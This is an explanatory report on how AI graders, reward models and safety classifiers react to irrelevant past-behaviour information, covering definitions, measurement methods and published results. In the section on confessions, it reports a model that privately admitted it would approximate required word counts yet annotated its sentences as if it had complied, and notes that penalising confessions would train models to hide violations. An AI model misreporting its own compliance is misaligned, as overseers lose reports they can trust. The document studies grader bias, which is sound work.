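# Whether AI graders and reward models can ignore irrelevant information about past behaviour

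## What AI graders are, and when past behaviour is irrelevant

An AI grader is a model that returns a score or verdict on a piece of work, a message, an action or a person's case. Companies use AI graders to compare chatbots, block dangerous requests, decide refund claims and supply the rewards from which other models learn. The current item is whatever the grader has to judge now. The input usually includes other information too, which may be an earlier request for something harmful, a criminal conviction, a low score on a previous draft, or a model's own admission that it cheated. A past-behaviour signal is any such information about earlier conduct or verdicts that is not part of the current item. These signals should sometimes affect the grader's judgement, but often they should not, and the question then is whether the grader can ignore them.

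### Three kinds of grader

The most flexible kind is the LLM judge, a general large language model (LLM) prompted to grade answers and respond in text. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the judge's input into an instruction, a question and one or more answers. The output is either a score for one answer or a choice between two. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reprints a well-known prompt for choosing between two answers, from the chat benchmark MT-Bench. The prompt contains instructions to compare two assistants' answers impartially and give a verdict of A, B or tie. It also contains instructions to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, presumably because judges don't reliably do so otherwise. It has no instruction about past behaviour.

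AI judges became popular as a cheap substitute for human raters of chatbots. They now also filter content, decide whether a draft needs another revision, and arbitrate between AI agents that share a task (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, 2026).

A reward model takes in a prompt and a candidate answer and outputs only a number. In a long conversation, the prompt includes every turn so far. Developers build a reward model by attaching a small layer to a language model, which turns the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single score. They then train the result on pairs of answers of which people preferred one. Lambert gives two uses for the score. It can rank several answers to the same prompt so that the best is kept, and it can provide the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces answers and shifts towards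 whatever scores well. A developer can ask an LLM judge to ignore something, but a standard reward model has no separate place for instructions, so it scores any such request as part of the text.

One variant, the process reward model, scores each step of a worked solution with all the earlier steps in its input. When it scores step five, for example, the input still includes any mistake made at step two. But the label for a step indicates whether that step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution as a whole is on course.

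Safety classifiers are models trained to label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a typical one. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, its input consists of a list of forbidden categories, the conversation, and an instruction to assess only the last message from the user or from the assistant. The first line of the output reads "safe" or "unsafe". If the message is unsafe, a second line lists the categories it violates. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Qwen3Guard, which adds a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on whose policy applies. One version checks a response piece by piece as another model writes it.

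These kinds overlap. The Qwen Team also used Qwen3Guard's labels as feedback in training, which made the classifier a source of reward, and Lambert classifies LLM judges under "generative reward modeling". The distinction still matters in practice because anyone can reword a judge's prompt, while a reward model's behaviour comes mostly from its training data.

### How past behaviour gets into the input

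Information about past behaviour most commonly reaches a grader through the conversation itself. When Llama Guard checks a user's message, Meta requires developers to leave out the assistant's reply. When it checks a reply, the input must also include the user's message, which provides context for judging the reply. In longer conversations, the input includes earlier turns too. Meta's sample prompt, for example, has a question about the colour of an apple before the answer about the sky that the classifier must assess. If the earlier question were about explosives instead, the input would contain a harmful request alongside the harmless answer being assessed.

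A person's record usually appears in the prompt as ordinary text among the facts of the case. *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had language models decide refund requests from short fact sheets. One sheet, for a computer game, gives the purchase date, the hours played and "no refunds in the past year". A prompt in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) describes two people arrested on drug charges in Washington, DC, one with no prior arrests and one with a past felony conviction, and asks which is more likely to be arrested again within four years.

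Earlier scores reach AI graders because software keeps them. Kapetanovic and colleagues describe three ways this happens. The score can be a tag on a revised draft, a label that one stage of a pipeline passes to the next, or the result of a model's earlier grading of itself. In their experiments, the tag was only a couple of lines giving the attempt number and the prior score. Reviewers' notes can reach the grader in the same way, and even a remark that an answer is a refined version of an earlier one gives the judge some information about its history.

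A grader's input can include verdicts on other cases because this saves money or is meant to keep its decisions consistent. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, points out that businesses often run many items through one conversation to save tokens, the fragments of text that providers charge for. When the judge reaches its eleventh item, the conversation already contains its ten previous answers. In the system that Yao and colleagues studied, a lookup tool fetched similar past requests, with the decision recorded for each, so that the model would apply the written policy consistently.

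The last signal comes from the model being graded. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which a model, after answering, is asked for a confession, a separate report on whether that answer broke any instructions. The report is rewarded only for honesty. A separate reward model scores it, and that score does not affect the reward for the main answer. If the grader of the main answer could see the report and mark the answer down for it, training would teach the model not to admit violations. Models also sometimes make admissions without being asked. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words. It noted in its private reasoning that it would have to approximate, then annotated its sentences with word counts as if it had complied. Any judge that sees the reasoning along with the answer also sees that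 admission.

### Two senses of irrelevance

In the first sense, the past-behaviour signal (M) is irrelevant when it is uninformative. This means that once the current item (X) is known, also knowing M doesn't change how likely each possible verdict is to be the correct one (Y).

$$P(Y \mid X, M) = P(Y \mid X)$$

In statistical terms, Y is independent of M given X. Kapetanovic and colleagues created such a case by attaching prior scores to 20 fixed texts. They drew the scores at random between 0 and 3.99 on a five-point scale, so the scores were unrelated to the quality of the texts and could not help anyone grade them.

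Kapetanovic and colleagues did not tell the judges that the earlier scores were random, however. It was not absurd for a judge to treat them as real, since real earlier scores often carry some information. The researchers note that seeing earlier scores can help calibrate human raters, whose individual scores are noisy. Because the earlier scores in the experiment were random, the facts did not justify any shift they caused in the judges' scores. But the experiment does not show how much weight a real earlier score would deserve, which depends on who gave it and how much the current grader is likely to miss.

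In the second sense, information is irrelevant when the rules of the task exclude it, even if it is predictive. The classifier in *SentGuard* (2026) checks a chatbot's reply sentence by sentence as it appears, and is prompted to judge only the current response, not the user's query. A harmful query surely makes a harmful reply more likely, but the classifier is judging the reply, and a polite refusal of a harmful request is safe. Courts draw a similar line when they refuse to treat a defendant's bad character as proof of the present charge. The felony conviction in the Washington prompt is fair evidence for the question in that prompt, which is about future arrests, but it would be poor evidence for a different question.

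Rules can also make past behaviour relevant. Yao and colleagues paraphrased several refund policies, including one from the games shop Steam. Under that policy, an account banned for cheating in a game loses the right to a refund on it, so a grader that ignored the ban would get the case wrong. Social networks apply rules like this on a large scale. *Predictive Response Optimization* (2025) describes how YouTube removes a channel after three strikes in 90 days, and how Facebook's restrictions grow with each further strike. One interviewee in *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) wanted penalties to take account of the offender's past violations.

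The account's history is still irrelevant to whether today's post breaks a rule, though it is relevant to what should happen to the account. Moderation involves at least these two questions. If a single prompt covers both, the grader sees the history while it is still judging the post.

Verdicts on other cases are sometimes relevant too. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026), retrieved precedents improved one moderation system's accuracy at picking the exact rule by 12.35, 5.20 and 22.20 points in three evaluations. A second system gained much less. Where written rules are vague, past decisions are part of what the rules mean, so a grader that can't see them has less information to judge by.

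### A programmer with a past

For example, suppose a programmer who once planted a security flaw in a company's software submits a new patch. Suppose also that 1% of patches from ordinary programmers contain a hidden flaw, compared with 10% of patches from programmers with this history. A reviewer who catches 80% of hidden flaws and never raises a false alarm reads the new patch and finds nothing.

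Write F for "the patch has a hidden flaw", C for "the review came back clean" and M for what is known of the programmer's past. Assume for now that the reviewer's catch rate is the same for everyone. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(F \mid C, M) = \frac{P(C \mid F)\,P(F \mid M)}{P(C \mid F)\,P(F \mid M) + P(C \mid \text{no } F)\,P(\text{no } F \mid M)}$$

For the ordinary programmer this is 0.2 × 0.01 divided by (0.2 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99), or about 0.2%. For the programmer with the history it is 0.2 × 0.10 divided by (0.2 × 0.10 + 1 × 0.90), or about 2.2%. Two identical patches with identical clean reviews therefore differ about elevenfold in their chance of being flawed. The true gap may be wider, since someone who plants flaws presumably hides them well. If the reviewer catches only half of that programmer's flaws, the 2.2% becomes 5.3%.

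This is consistent with the first definition. The code determines whether the flaw is there, so the author's past would be irrelevant to a reviewer who missed nothing in X. But real reviewers take in only part of X, and the author's past is evidence about what they missed. Better reviewers miss less, so the past matters less to them. At a catch rate of 99%, the two probabilities fall to roughly 0.01% and 0.1%. The same is true of AI graders, so a signal that deserves some weight from a weak grader may deserve almost none from a strong one.

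Suppose instead that the company has a stated test, say that a function must return the right total for twenty listed invoices, and the grader has to report whether the patch passes. Someone runs the test and all twenty totals are right. A patch that fails the test can't produce that result, so by Bayes' rule the probability that this patch fails is zero, whatever the prior. The patch passes even if the programmer has planted a hundred flaws in the past. A grader that marks it as failing, or lowers its score on this question, has made a mistake.

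Even on the question about hidden flaws, the history supports only a limited conclusion. With a flaw rate of 2.2%, about 45 out of 46 such patches are clean. That risk is a good reason to ask for a second reviewer, but it doesn't justify reporting a vulnerability that nobody has found.

Graders should therefore use history selectively, since ignoring all of it would cause other errors. OpenAI has some evidence for this from a related problem, how a chatbot replies to users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to use earlier signs of distress or harmful intent when it reads a later request, and introduces short notes that carry such signs from one conversation into another. In internal tests on deliberately hard cases within one long conversation, safe responses improved by 50% where the risk was suicide or self-harm and by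 16% where it was harm to others. Users in ordinary chats showed no meaningful preference between replies with the notes and replies without them. A request that looks innocent on its own may not be innocent given what came before it, and in such cases the past is part of the current item's meaning.

### Counterfactual invariance

For signals that are irrelevant in either sense, there is a simple standard. Take two inputs with the same current item that differ only in the past-behaviour signal, which together make a counterfactual pair. The grader's output should be the same for both:

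$$g(x, m) = g(x, m')$$

Here g is the grader, x the current item, and m and m′ two versions of the signal, one of which may be no signal at all. If g is an LLM judge whose answers vary from run to run, the equality has to hold for the distribution of answers, not for each answer. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applies this condition to reward models under the name of counterfactual invariance, an idea it takes from Veitch and colleagues (2021). The paper is mainly concerned with features of the response itself, such as length, and notes how hard it is to turn a response of length 100 into the same response at length 50. Past behaviour is usually easier to remove, because the conviction or the old score is on a separate line that can be deleted without changing the current item. The exception is an item that refers back, such as "now do the same for the other account",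 which means something else once the earlier turn is gone.

Invariance rules out only one kind of failure. *Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) separates judgement bias, where something irrelevant to the task changes the verdict, from judgement error, where the judge lacks the knowledge or skill to assess the answer. A grader that gave every patch three out of five would satisfy the invariance formula but be useless. The paper's formula for an ideal judge is too strict for this report's purposes, because it lets the verdict depend only on the instruction and the quality of the answers, not on any other context. Llama Guard could not work that way, because "about two tablespoons" is a safe or unsafe reply depending on the question. So before anyone can apply the test, they have to decide from the task which parts of the history belong to x and which to m.

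## How the effect of past-behaviour information is measured

In the basic experiment, the experimenter has the grader judge a set of items without the past-behaviour signal, then adds the signal, changes nothing else, and has the grader judge the same items again. Most graders vary a little from run to run, so experimenters usually repeat both judgements several times before comparing them item by item.

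In the prior-score experiment by Kapetanovic and colleagues, each judge scored the same 20 texts, one per task, all written by GPT-5.2. The judges scored each text under three prompts: a plain one, one that called the text a revision, and one that also gave an attempt number and a prior score. Each prompt ran 100 times at each of four temperatures, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The second prompt was meant to separate the effect of the word "revision" from the effect of the other information. It did so only partly, because the third prompt added both an attempt number and a prior score, and either could have caused a difference in scores between the second and third prompts.

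In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had judges compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by older software, in five versions: with no labels, true labels, swapped labels, an impressive but meaningless badge, or swapped labels that the experimenters later corrected. The last version would suit studies of past misconduct well, because it can show whether withdrawing a false accusation removes its effect on the verdict.

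### Why the signal should be random

Comparing work by people with real bad records to work by people with clean ones is a poor test, because the first group may have done worse work and deserve lower scores. Keeping the text fixed removes this problem, since each item is compared only with itself under a different stated history.

Even when the text is frozen, a real history may justify part of any drop in the score, as with the programmer's patches. If the experimenter assigns the signals at random, or at least independently of quality, they can't justify any of the drop, so a systematic shift has to be a mistake. Freezing the text is enough when the rules of the task exclude the signal outright, because any shift then breaks those rules.

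### The measures

Let $s_i^0$ be the grader's average score for item $i$ without the signal and $s_i^1$ its average score with it. Over $n$ items, the score shift is

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(s_i^1 - s_i^0\right)$$

A shift of 0.3 is large on a scale where scores hardly vary and small on one where they vary a lot. Cohen's d therefore divides the shift by a standard deviation (SD), a measure of spread. Kapetanovic and colleagues use the spread of the scores themselves, where $\mu$ is a mean and $\sigma$ an SD:

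$$d = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2)/2}}$$

Temkit also reports a d, but divides the average change by the SD of the changes, which can give a very different value. If scores have an SD of 1.0 and the signal lowers each one by about 0.3, with an SD of 0.1 for those changes, dividing by the SD of the scores gives a d of 0.3 and dividing by the SD of the changes gives 3. The d values in these papers are therefore not comparable.

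For graders that answer yes or no, Temkit defines a bias score as the change in the probability of the answer that dominated the history. A negative score after a run of "no" answers should therefore mean fewer "no" verdicts, but Temkit describes such scores as a move towards "no", so the direction of the effect is less clear than its size.

Other measures count verdicts. Write $v_i^0$ and $v_i^1$ for the verdicts without and with the signal, $t_i$ for the correct verdict, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Then

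$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\mathbb{1}[v_i^1 \neq v_i^0]$$

$$\text{harmful flip rate} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i^0 = t_i \text{ and } v_i^1 \neq t_i]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}[v_i^0 = t_i]}$$

Ye and colleagues report one minus the flip rate and call it the robustness rate. Zhou and colleagues call the harmful flip rate the bias sensitivity rate. The harmful flip rate is calculated as a share of the verdicts that were originally correct. In a test by Kapetanovic and colleagues, 17 of 167 correct verdicts became wrong, a rate of 10.2%. Dividing by all 219 items would give 7.8%.

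Where a grader accepts anything that scores at least $\tau$, the change in acceptance is

$$\Delta A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\left(\mathbb{1}[s_i^1 \ge \tau] - \mathbb{1}[s_i^0 \ge \tau]\right)$$

Which grader looks worse can depend on the measure. With the acceptance threshold at 4.0 out of 5, the prior-score prompt lowered DeepSeek-R1's scores by 0.27 and its acceptance rate by 4.4 percentage points. It lowered Qwen2.5-7B's scores slightly less, by 0.23, but its acceptance rate fell by 8.9 points. Verdict changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average, which is presumably part of why Temkit found changed verdicts in 15.3% of test conditions but an average shift of about five points.

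### An invented example

In this made-up example, a grader judges 100 pieces of work twice, first without any history and then with a note that the author once cheated. It accepts 70 without the note and 58 with it.

| | Accepted with the note | Rejected with the note | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted without the note | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| Rejected without the note | 4 | 26 | 30 |
| Total | 58 | 42 | 100 |

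Sixteen verdicts changed from accept to reject and 4 changed from reject to accept. The gross effect is 20 changed verdicts, and the net effect is a loss of 12 acceptances. Comparing only the two acceptance totals would therefore miss 8 of the changes.

These changes in decisions could come from a tiny shift in scores. Suppose the grader accepts items that score at least 4.0, the 16 newly rejected items fell from 4.0 to 3.9, the 4 newly accepted ones rose from 3.9 to 4.0, and no other score changed. The average over all 100 items would fall by only 0.012. Another signal might lower the 54 items that were accepted both times from 5.0 to 4.0, which would reduce the average by 0.54 without changing any decisions.

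Now suppose the correct verdicts are known, and the grader got 80 of the 100 right without the note. If adding the note made 15 of those 80 wrong and corrected 5 of the other 20, the harmful flip rate is 18.75% and the helpful flip rate is 25%. Accuracy still drops from 80% to 70%, because the harmful rate applies to four times as many verdicts.

Some of the 20 flips would have happened anyway. To find out how many, the experimenter runs the grader a second time without the note. Say that 6 verdicts change, 3 each way. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, call the difference the excess:

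$$\text{excess} = \text{flip rate with the signal} - \text{flip rate on a plain repeat}$$

Here it is 20 − 6, or 14 points. Chance would produce about as many upward flips as the 4 observed, but far fewer downward flips than the 16 observed. If the note had no effect, upward and downward flips would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would occur only about 1.2% of the time.

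### How much verdicts change by themselves

Plain repeats are worth running because this background noise is often as large as the effects people are looking for. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare two models' answers to 50 prompts ten times each, at temperature zero, which should remove nearly all randomness. The average flip rate was still 6.4%. All ten runs agreed on 40 prompts, and the rate on the other ten was 32%. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a rate of about 14% for two judges at temperature 1. Across the 15 judges in *Reliability without Validity* (2026), individual runs matched the judge's own majority verdict between 92% and 99.5% of the time, depending on the judge and the benchmark.

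Ignoring chance flips can reverse a comparison between graders. Lukassen and colleagues tested seven LLM judges and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The typical typed model looked more robust than the typical 2026 LLM judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by flip rate alone, but in only three when measured by the excess over chance. Typed models hardly ever change a verdict by chance, so nearly all of their flips came from the cue. The excess is slightly too low for noisy graders, because a chance flip sometimes cancels one caused by the cue.

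In most of the tests in the same experiments, cues flipped 30% of the typed models' verdicts that had a probability below 0.6, and 3% of those above 0.9. In four of the tests, the probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of prompts without changing the verdict. A user who needs only the verdict can ignore these shifts, but they matter a good deal if the probability is used as a reward in training.

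### Control conditions

Even a large excess does not show that the grader reacted to misconduct, because it may react to any extra sentence. The obvious control is a neutral note of the same length, in the same place and format. For example, "this author has previously submitted work with invented data" can be compared with "this author has previously submitted work in another format". Lukassen and colleagues included such a control when they tested notes about an assistant's identity, comparing identities such as "refugee" with the neutral "software engineer". For the typical typed model, the identity notes had an excess of 3 points, which would have looked like prejudice on its own, but the neutral note had an excess of 4, so there was no sign of a reaction to the identities themselves.

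For signals in earlier turns of a conversation, the equivalent is filler that contains no judgements. Temkit replaced 50 earlier verdicts, half "yes" and half "no", with trivia such as the capital of France. The average shift fell from 0.30 to 0.05 in one model and from 0.45 to 0.18 in another. Some of the effect therefore came from simply having a long conversation, but most of it depended on the earlier verdicts.

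Studies should test positive information about an author's past behaviour as well as negative information. If praise raises scores and blame lowers them, the grader is responding to whether the history is good or bad. If both lower scores, any history makes the grader harsher, and researchers who tested only negative information would mistake this for a penalty for bad past behaviour.

When a judge compares two answers, the measured effect of a signal also depends on which answer carries it. When Lukassen and colleagues put a fake citation on the worse answer, the typical typed model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When they put one on the better answer, accuracy fell to 41%. In both cases, the models marked down the answer with the citation. A misconduct note attached only to weaker answers would likewise make a biased judge look more accurate.

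The last control is a case where the history is relevant and the verdict should change. Without it, a grader that ignores all history gets a perfect result. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studied judges that can gather evidence themselves, and gave them somebody else's verdict before they started. An instruction not to defer to that verdict cut harmful flips from 18% to 5%. Measuring only harmful flips would have missed that the instruction also cut helpful flips, where the stated verdict corrected a judge that had been wrong, from 30% to 12%.

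Two other experiments show that graders do worse without relevant context. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), accuracy on cases settled by a written rule was 89.4% without precedents and between 94.7% and 97.0% with precedents whose outcomes another model had decided afresh. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) hid a task's formal requirements from a judge, as if they were in a system prompt it could not see. Revisions based on that judge's reports broke 66 requirements and fixed 28.

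When a change to the input should change the verdict, an unchanged verdict counts as a failure. Lukassen and colleagues scored one test this way because the perturbation broke the reasoning of the better answer, so a good judge should have changed its verdict. A test of past behaviour could do the same with, say, a refund policy that excludes banned accounts, where adding the ban should flip the verdict.

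### Counting items, not calls

Scoring the same text 100 times only shows more precisely how the grader treats that text. Kapetanovic and colleagues collected 185,271 usable scores on 20 texts, and the small number of texts limits how far their result extends to others. They accounted for this with a bootstrap over tasks. They drew 20 tasks from the 20 with repetition allowed, recomputed the shift, repeated this 10,000 times, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results.

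A formula from survey sampling gives a feel for the size of the problem. If $N$ measurements come in groups of $m$ per item, and $\rho$ is the correlation between measurements of the same item, the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Temkit had 8,387 measurements on 63 items, or about 133 per item. Measurements of the same item had a correlation of 0.066, so the full set provides about as much information as 870 independent measurements. If the correlation were 1, it would provide only as much as 63.

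*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the matching correction for a standard error, the usual measure of how uncertain an average is. Let $e_i$ be the distance of score $i$ from the overall mean of all $n$ scores. The correction adds up the products $e_i e_j$ over every ordered pair of different scores from the same cluster:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{\substack{i \neq j \\ \text{same cluster}}} e_i\, e_j$$

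When scores in the same cluster are high or low together, the products of their deviations from the mean are positive and the error bar widens. For a paired experiment, the calculation uses changes in score instead of the scores themselves, and each item is a cluster.

The correction needs a fair number of clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a conventional minimum of about 50 and reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests designed for a 5% false-alarm rate have a rate of 8% to 12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the standard formulas below a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian methods that model the clusters directly. By these standards 20 texts is a small sample, and bootstrap intervals based on them are probably somewhat too narrow.

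### Whether the grader mentions the cue

LLM judges usually explain their verdicts, so an easier check would be to read the explanations and see whether they mention past behaviour. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested how well that works in *The Judge Who Never Admits*. They gave six judges 100 pairs of answers to factual questions from the Reddit forum ELI5 and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. After each pair, they added a sentence with invented labels, for instance that one response dated from 1950 and the other from 2025. They swapped the labels in a second run. The judge picked the better response and gave a short reason. The acknowledgement rate is the share of reasons that mention the label.

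The rate at which judges mentioned the labels was usually close to zero, averaging 10% for the factual questions and 2% for the creative texts. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on the creative texts shifted by 71 points towards whichever response carried the 2025 label, but it never mentioned the date. GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points towards answers labelled as an expert's over answers of unknown origin, and it never mentioned the source. *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier study of the same design with two judges, found no mentions of the labels.

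There were exceptions on the factual questions, where Gemma 3 27B mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 235B in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. Mentioning a label doesn't prove that it had an effect, either. Qwen3 referred to the author's ethnicity in 46% of its reasons on the same questions, but its choices moved by only 3 points. Whether a model mentions a label is therefore weak evidence of whether the label affected its choice, and a counterfactual pair is a much better test than the model's explanation.

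Marioriyad and colleagues define their verdict shift rate as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped, but they report the difference in how often the judge picked the first response. This is a net figure, so some values are negative, and ten verdicts flipping each way would give zero. They also asked for concise reasons, which may have left little room to mention the label. The labels described who wrote a text or when, so the study doesn't measure how often judges mention past misconduct. The models are also old by now.

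Counting mentions misses subtler effects on the explanation. Tapwal and colleagues measure how much the explanation's wording changes on items where the verdict is the same with and without misleading labels. The same method could detect a judge that still accepts work from someone with a bad record but describes it more coldly.

### What the general test suites cover

Several benchmarks collect tests of this kind, but a good result on one of them may not show that a grader can ignore past behaviour. The best known, CALM (Ye et al., 2024), has twelve tests, none of which adds a record of misconduct. They include the order and length of the answers, fake citations, claims about what most people prefer, emotional tone, and the author's membership of a minority. One adds an irrelevant personal detail, that the answer's author loves pasta.

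CALM's nearest test measures "refinement-aware" bias by having the judge score a revised answer with or without its revision history. Including the history raised average scores for four judges and lowered them for two, by between 1% and 6%. The history is information about earlier work, but it includes no claim that the work was bad or that anyone did wrong. Lukassen and colleagues left this test out when they reran CALM on judges from 2026, because typed decision models do not write answers that they could refine.

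JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, is newer and covers reward models as well as LLM judges. It has 4,504 test items for twelve biases, seven of which concern the style of the answer. The rest are position, gender, race, a claimed majority, and a phrase between the two answers ("wait, wait") that makes the second look like a correction of the first. To isolate each bias, the researchers kept the rejected answer to at most twice the length of the preferred one, except in the length test. They also had a strong model check that the better answer was still better in most of the rewritten pairs. Harmful flip rates averaged 10.2% for the most robust judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 42.4% for the least robust. These figures include flips that would have happened if the judge had simply been run again on the original pair.

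Neither suite includes an earlier harmful request, a conviction, a previous low score or a confession, so a good result on either is weak evidence of how a grader treats them. The gap is widest for reward models, on which Zhou and colleagues ran only nine of their twelve tests. They left out both tests that add something to the surrounding context, because a reward model scores one answer at a time and so cannot be given a claim that most people prefer the other one. But a reward model's input also includes the conversation before the answer, which could contain an earlier harmful request.

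## Earlier misconduct in the conversation or task being graded

The misconduct closest to a graded reply is usually the request that led to it. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) rates requests and replies separately. In one of its examples, a user asks how to write an article about carrying out a mass shooting, and GPT-4 replies that it can't assist. The request has a severity of 3 for violence, and the reply has a severity of 0 in every category. A safety classifier grading the reply should therefore label it safe. It may not, because the request is in the same input, and in many datasets a harmful request usually comes with a harmful reply.

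### A safe reply to a harmful request

A classifier tends to learn whatever predicts its training labels. If harmful replies mostly follow harmful requests, and harmless replies mostly follow harmless requests, the classifier can predict most reply labels from the request alone. Requests are also shorter and often blunter than replies, so they may be easier to learn from.

The general part of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how strong the correlation can be. It has 600 request-reply pairs sampled from three existing safety datasets, with each pair in English and seven Southeast Asian languages.

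| | Safe reply | Harmful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Safe request | 1,992 | 16 |
| Harmful request | 800 | 1,992 |

A classifier that ignored the replies and copied each request's label would get 3,984 of these 4,800 pairs right, or 83%. Nearly all its mistakes would be on safe replies to harmful requests.

Tasawong and colleagues tested whether a harmful request affects how Llama Guard 3 8B, a predecessor of Llama Guard 4, classifies the reply. They ran the classifier on replies with and without the request included. When the request was harmful and the reply safe, it labelled both harmful in 4% of pairs with the request included and 1% without it. When both were harmful, it flagged the request but labelled the reply safe in 16% of pairs with the request included and 26% without it. The researchers conclude that a harmful request makes the classifier more likely to flag a reply, whatever the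 reply contains.

Seeing the request increased the classifier's false alarms by 3 points, which is a bias because a refusal is safe whatever came before it. But it also reduced misses by 10 points, so removing the request would be a poor fix for this classifier. Some of the additional unsafe replies may have been caught because of the same bias, and others because they make sense only alongside the request.

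Classification was much less accurate for harmful replies to safe requests, and Llama Guard 3 misclassified over 99% of these pairs. The labels are a likelier cause than the safe requests, because removing the request hardly changed the results for pairs with safe requests. The benchmark has a middle label, "sensitive", which the researchers counted as safe for requests and harmful for replies. In the part about local culture, 830 pairs have that label for both request and reply, so they counted as safe requests with harmful replies. If the analysis pooled the benchmark's two parts, most of the misclassified pairs are borderline cases.

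The overall error rates vary widely between classifiers. The table below covers English replies in the general part, with the request shown to the classifier. The false-alarm rates are published, and the miss rates are calculated from them and the published F1 scores, which combine misses and false alarms.

| Classifier | Safe replies flagged | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B (prompted) | 46.1% | 5% |
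| Gemma 3 4B (prompted) | 39.5% | 6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (prompted) | 26.4% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS 20B (prompted) | 22.6% | 13% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 14.3% | 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 8.6% | 47% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 7.4% | 27% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 6.9% | 33% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 2.0% | 73% |

A high false-alarm rate doesn't prove that a classifier is influenced by the request. Gemma 3 27B flagged about 161 of the 349 safe English replies, but only 100 of the 349 followed a harmful request. At least 61 of its false alarms were therefore on safe replies to safe requests, which suggests that it flags too many replies in general.

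### What the request predicts

Giving a reply the same harmfulness label as its request works badly once models refuse most harmful requests. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) had seven open-weight models answer about 6,000 prompts, 53% of them labelled malicious. An LLM judge, which matched two human annotators on 95% and 93% of a sample, classified only 3.66% of the 41,944 replies as complying with a malicious intent. The prompt's label matched the reply's label in 50.46% of pairs, close to what chance would produce.

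Part of that mismatch arises because about five in six of the malicious prompts come from datasets that define "malicious" as prompt injection, an attempt to override a model's instructions that need not ask for anything dangerous. But models also replied differently to the same prompt. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful reply from at least one of the seven models, 159 did so from exactly one model and only 18 from all seven, so a single label per prompt could not be right for every reply.

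Mishra and colleagues then tested five classifiers on 6,998 pairs, of which 3.56% were harmful, showing them either the prompt alone or the prompt with the reply. The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve. A perfect ranking of the pairs scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.036, the share of harmful pairs. The researchers had fine-tuned the classifiers in the last two columns on prompts and full replies from the same collection.

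| Classifier | As released, prompt only | As released, with reply | Fine-tuned, prompt only | Fine-tuned, with reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.444 | 0.683 |
| Prompt-Guard-2 | 0.302 | 0.357 | 0.459 | 0.646 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.037 | 0.252 | 0.052 | 0.885 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.041 | 0.615 | 0.379 | 0.685 |
| LAYA | 0.060 | 0.099 | 0.510 | 0.706 |

Given only the prompt, Llama Guard as released ranked the pairs no better than chance. It flagged roughly 3,500 of the 6,998 pairs, including 182 of the 249 harmful ones. After fine-tuning, four of the five classifiers scored 0.38 to 0.51 from the prompt alone, more than ten times the chance level. The prompt carries information about the reply, which is why a classifier might learn to rely on it. But more than half of the pairs these four would block using only the prompt are safe.

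Fine-tuned Llama Guard is the exception. It had the best score when it could see the reply and scored almost zero when it couldn't, so a classifier can evidently learn to judge what the model wrote. But the experiment doesn't measure how much a harmful prompt affects a classifier that can also see the reply. Measuring that would require testing the same refusal after a harmful prompt and after a harmless one.

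### Longer conversations

A grader may have to judge only the last turn of a conversation in which the user made a harmful request several turns earlier and has since moved on to something innocent. The direct test of whether the earlier request affects the grade would place the same harmless final exchange after either a harmful exchange or a neutral one of the same length. For a reward model, the test would compare scores, preferably for both a good and a bad final answer, to see whether the gap between the two answers' scores changes too. There seems to be no published test of this kind for either AI graders or reward models.

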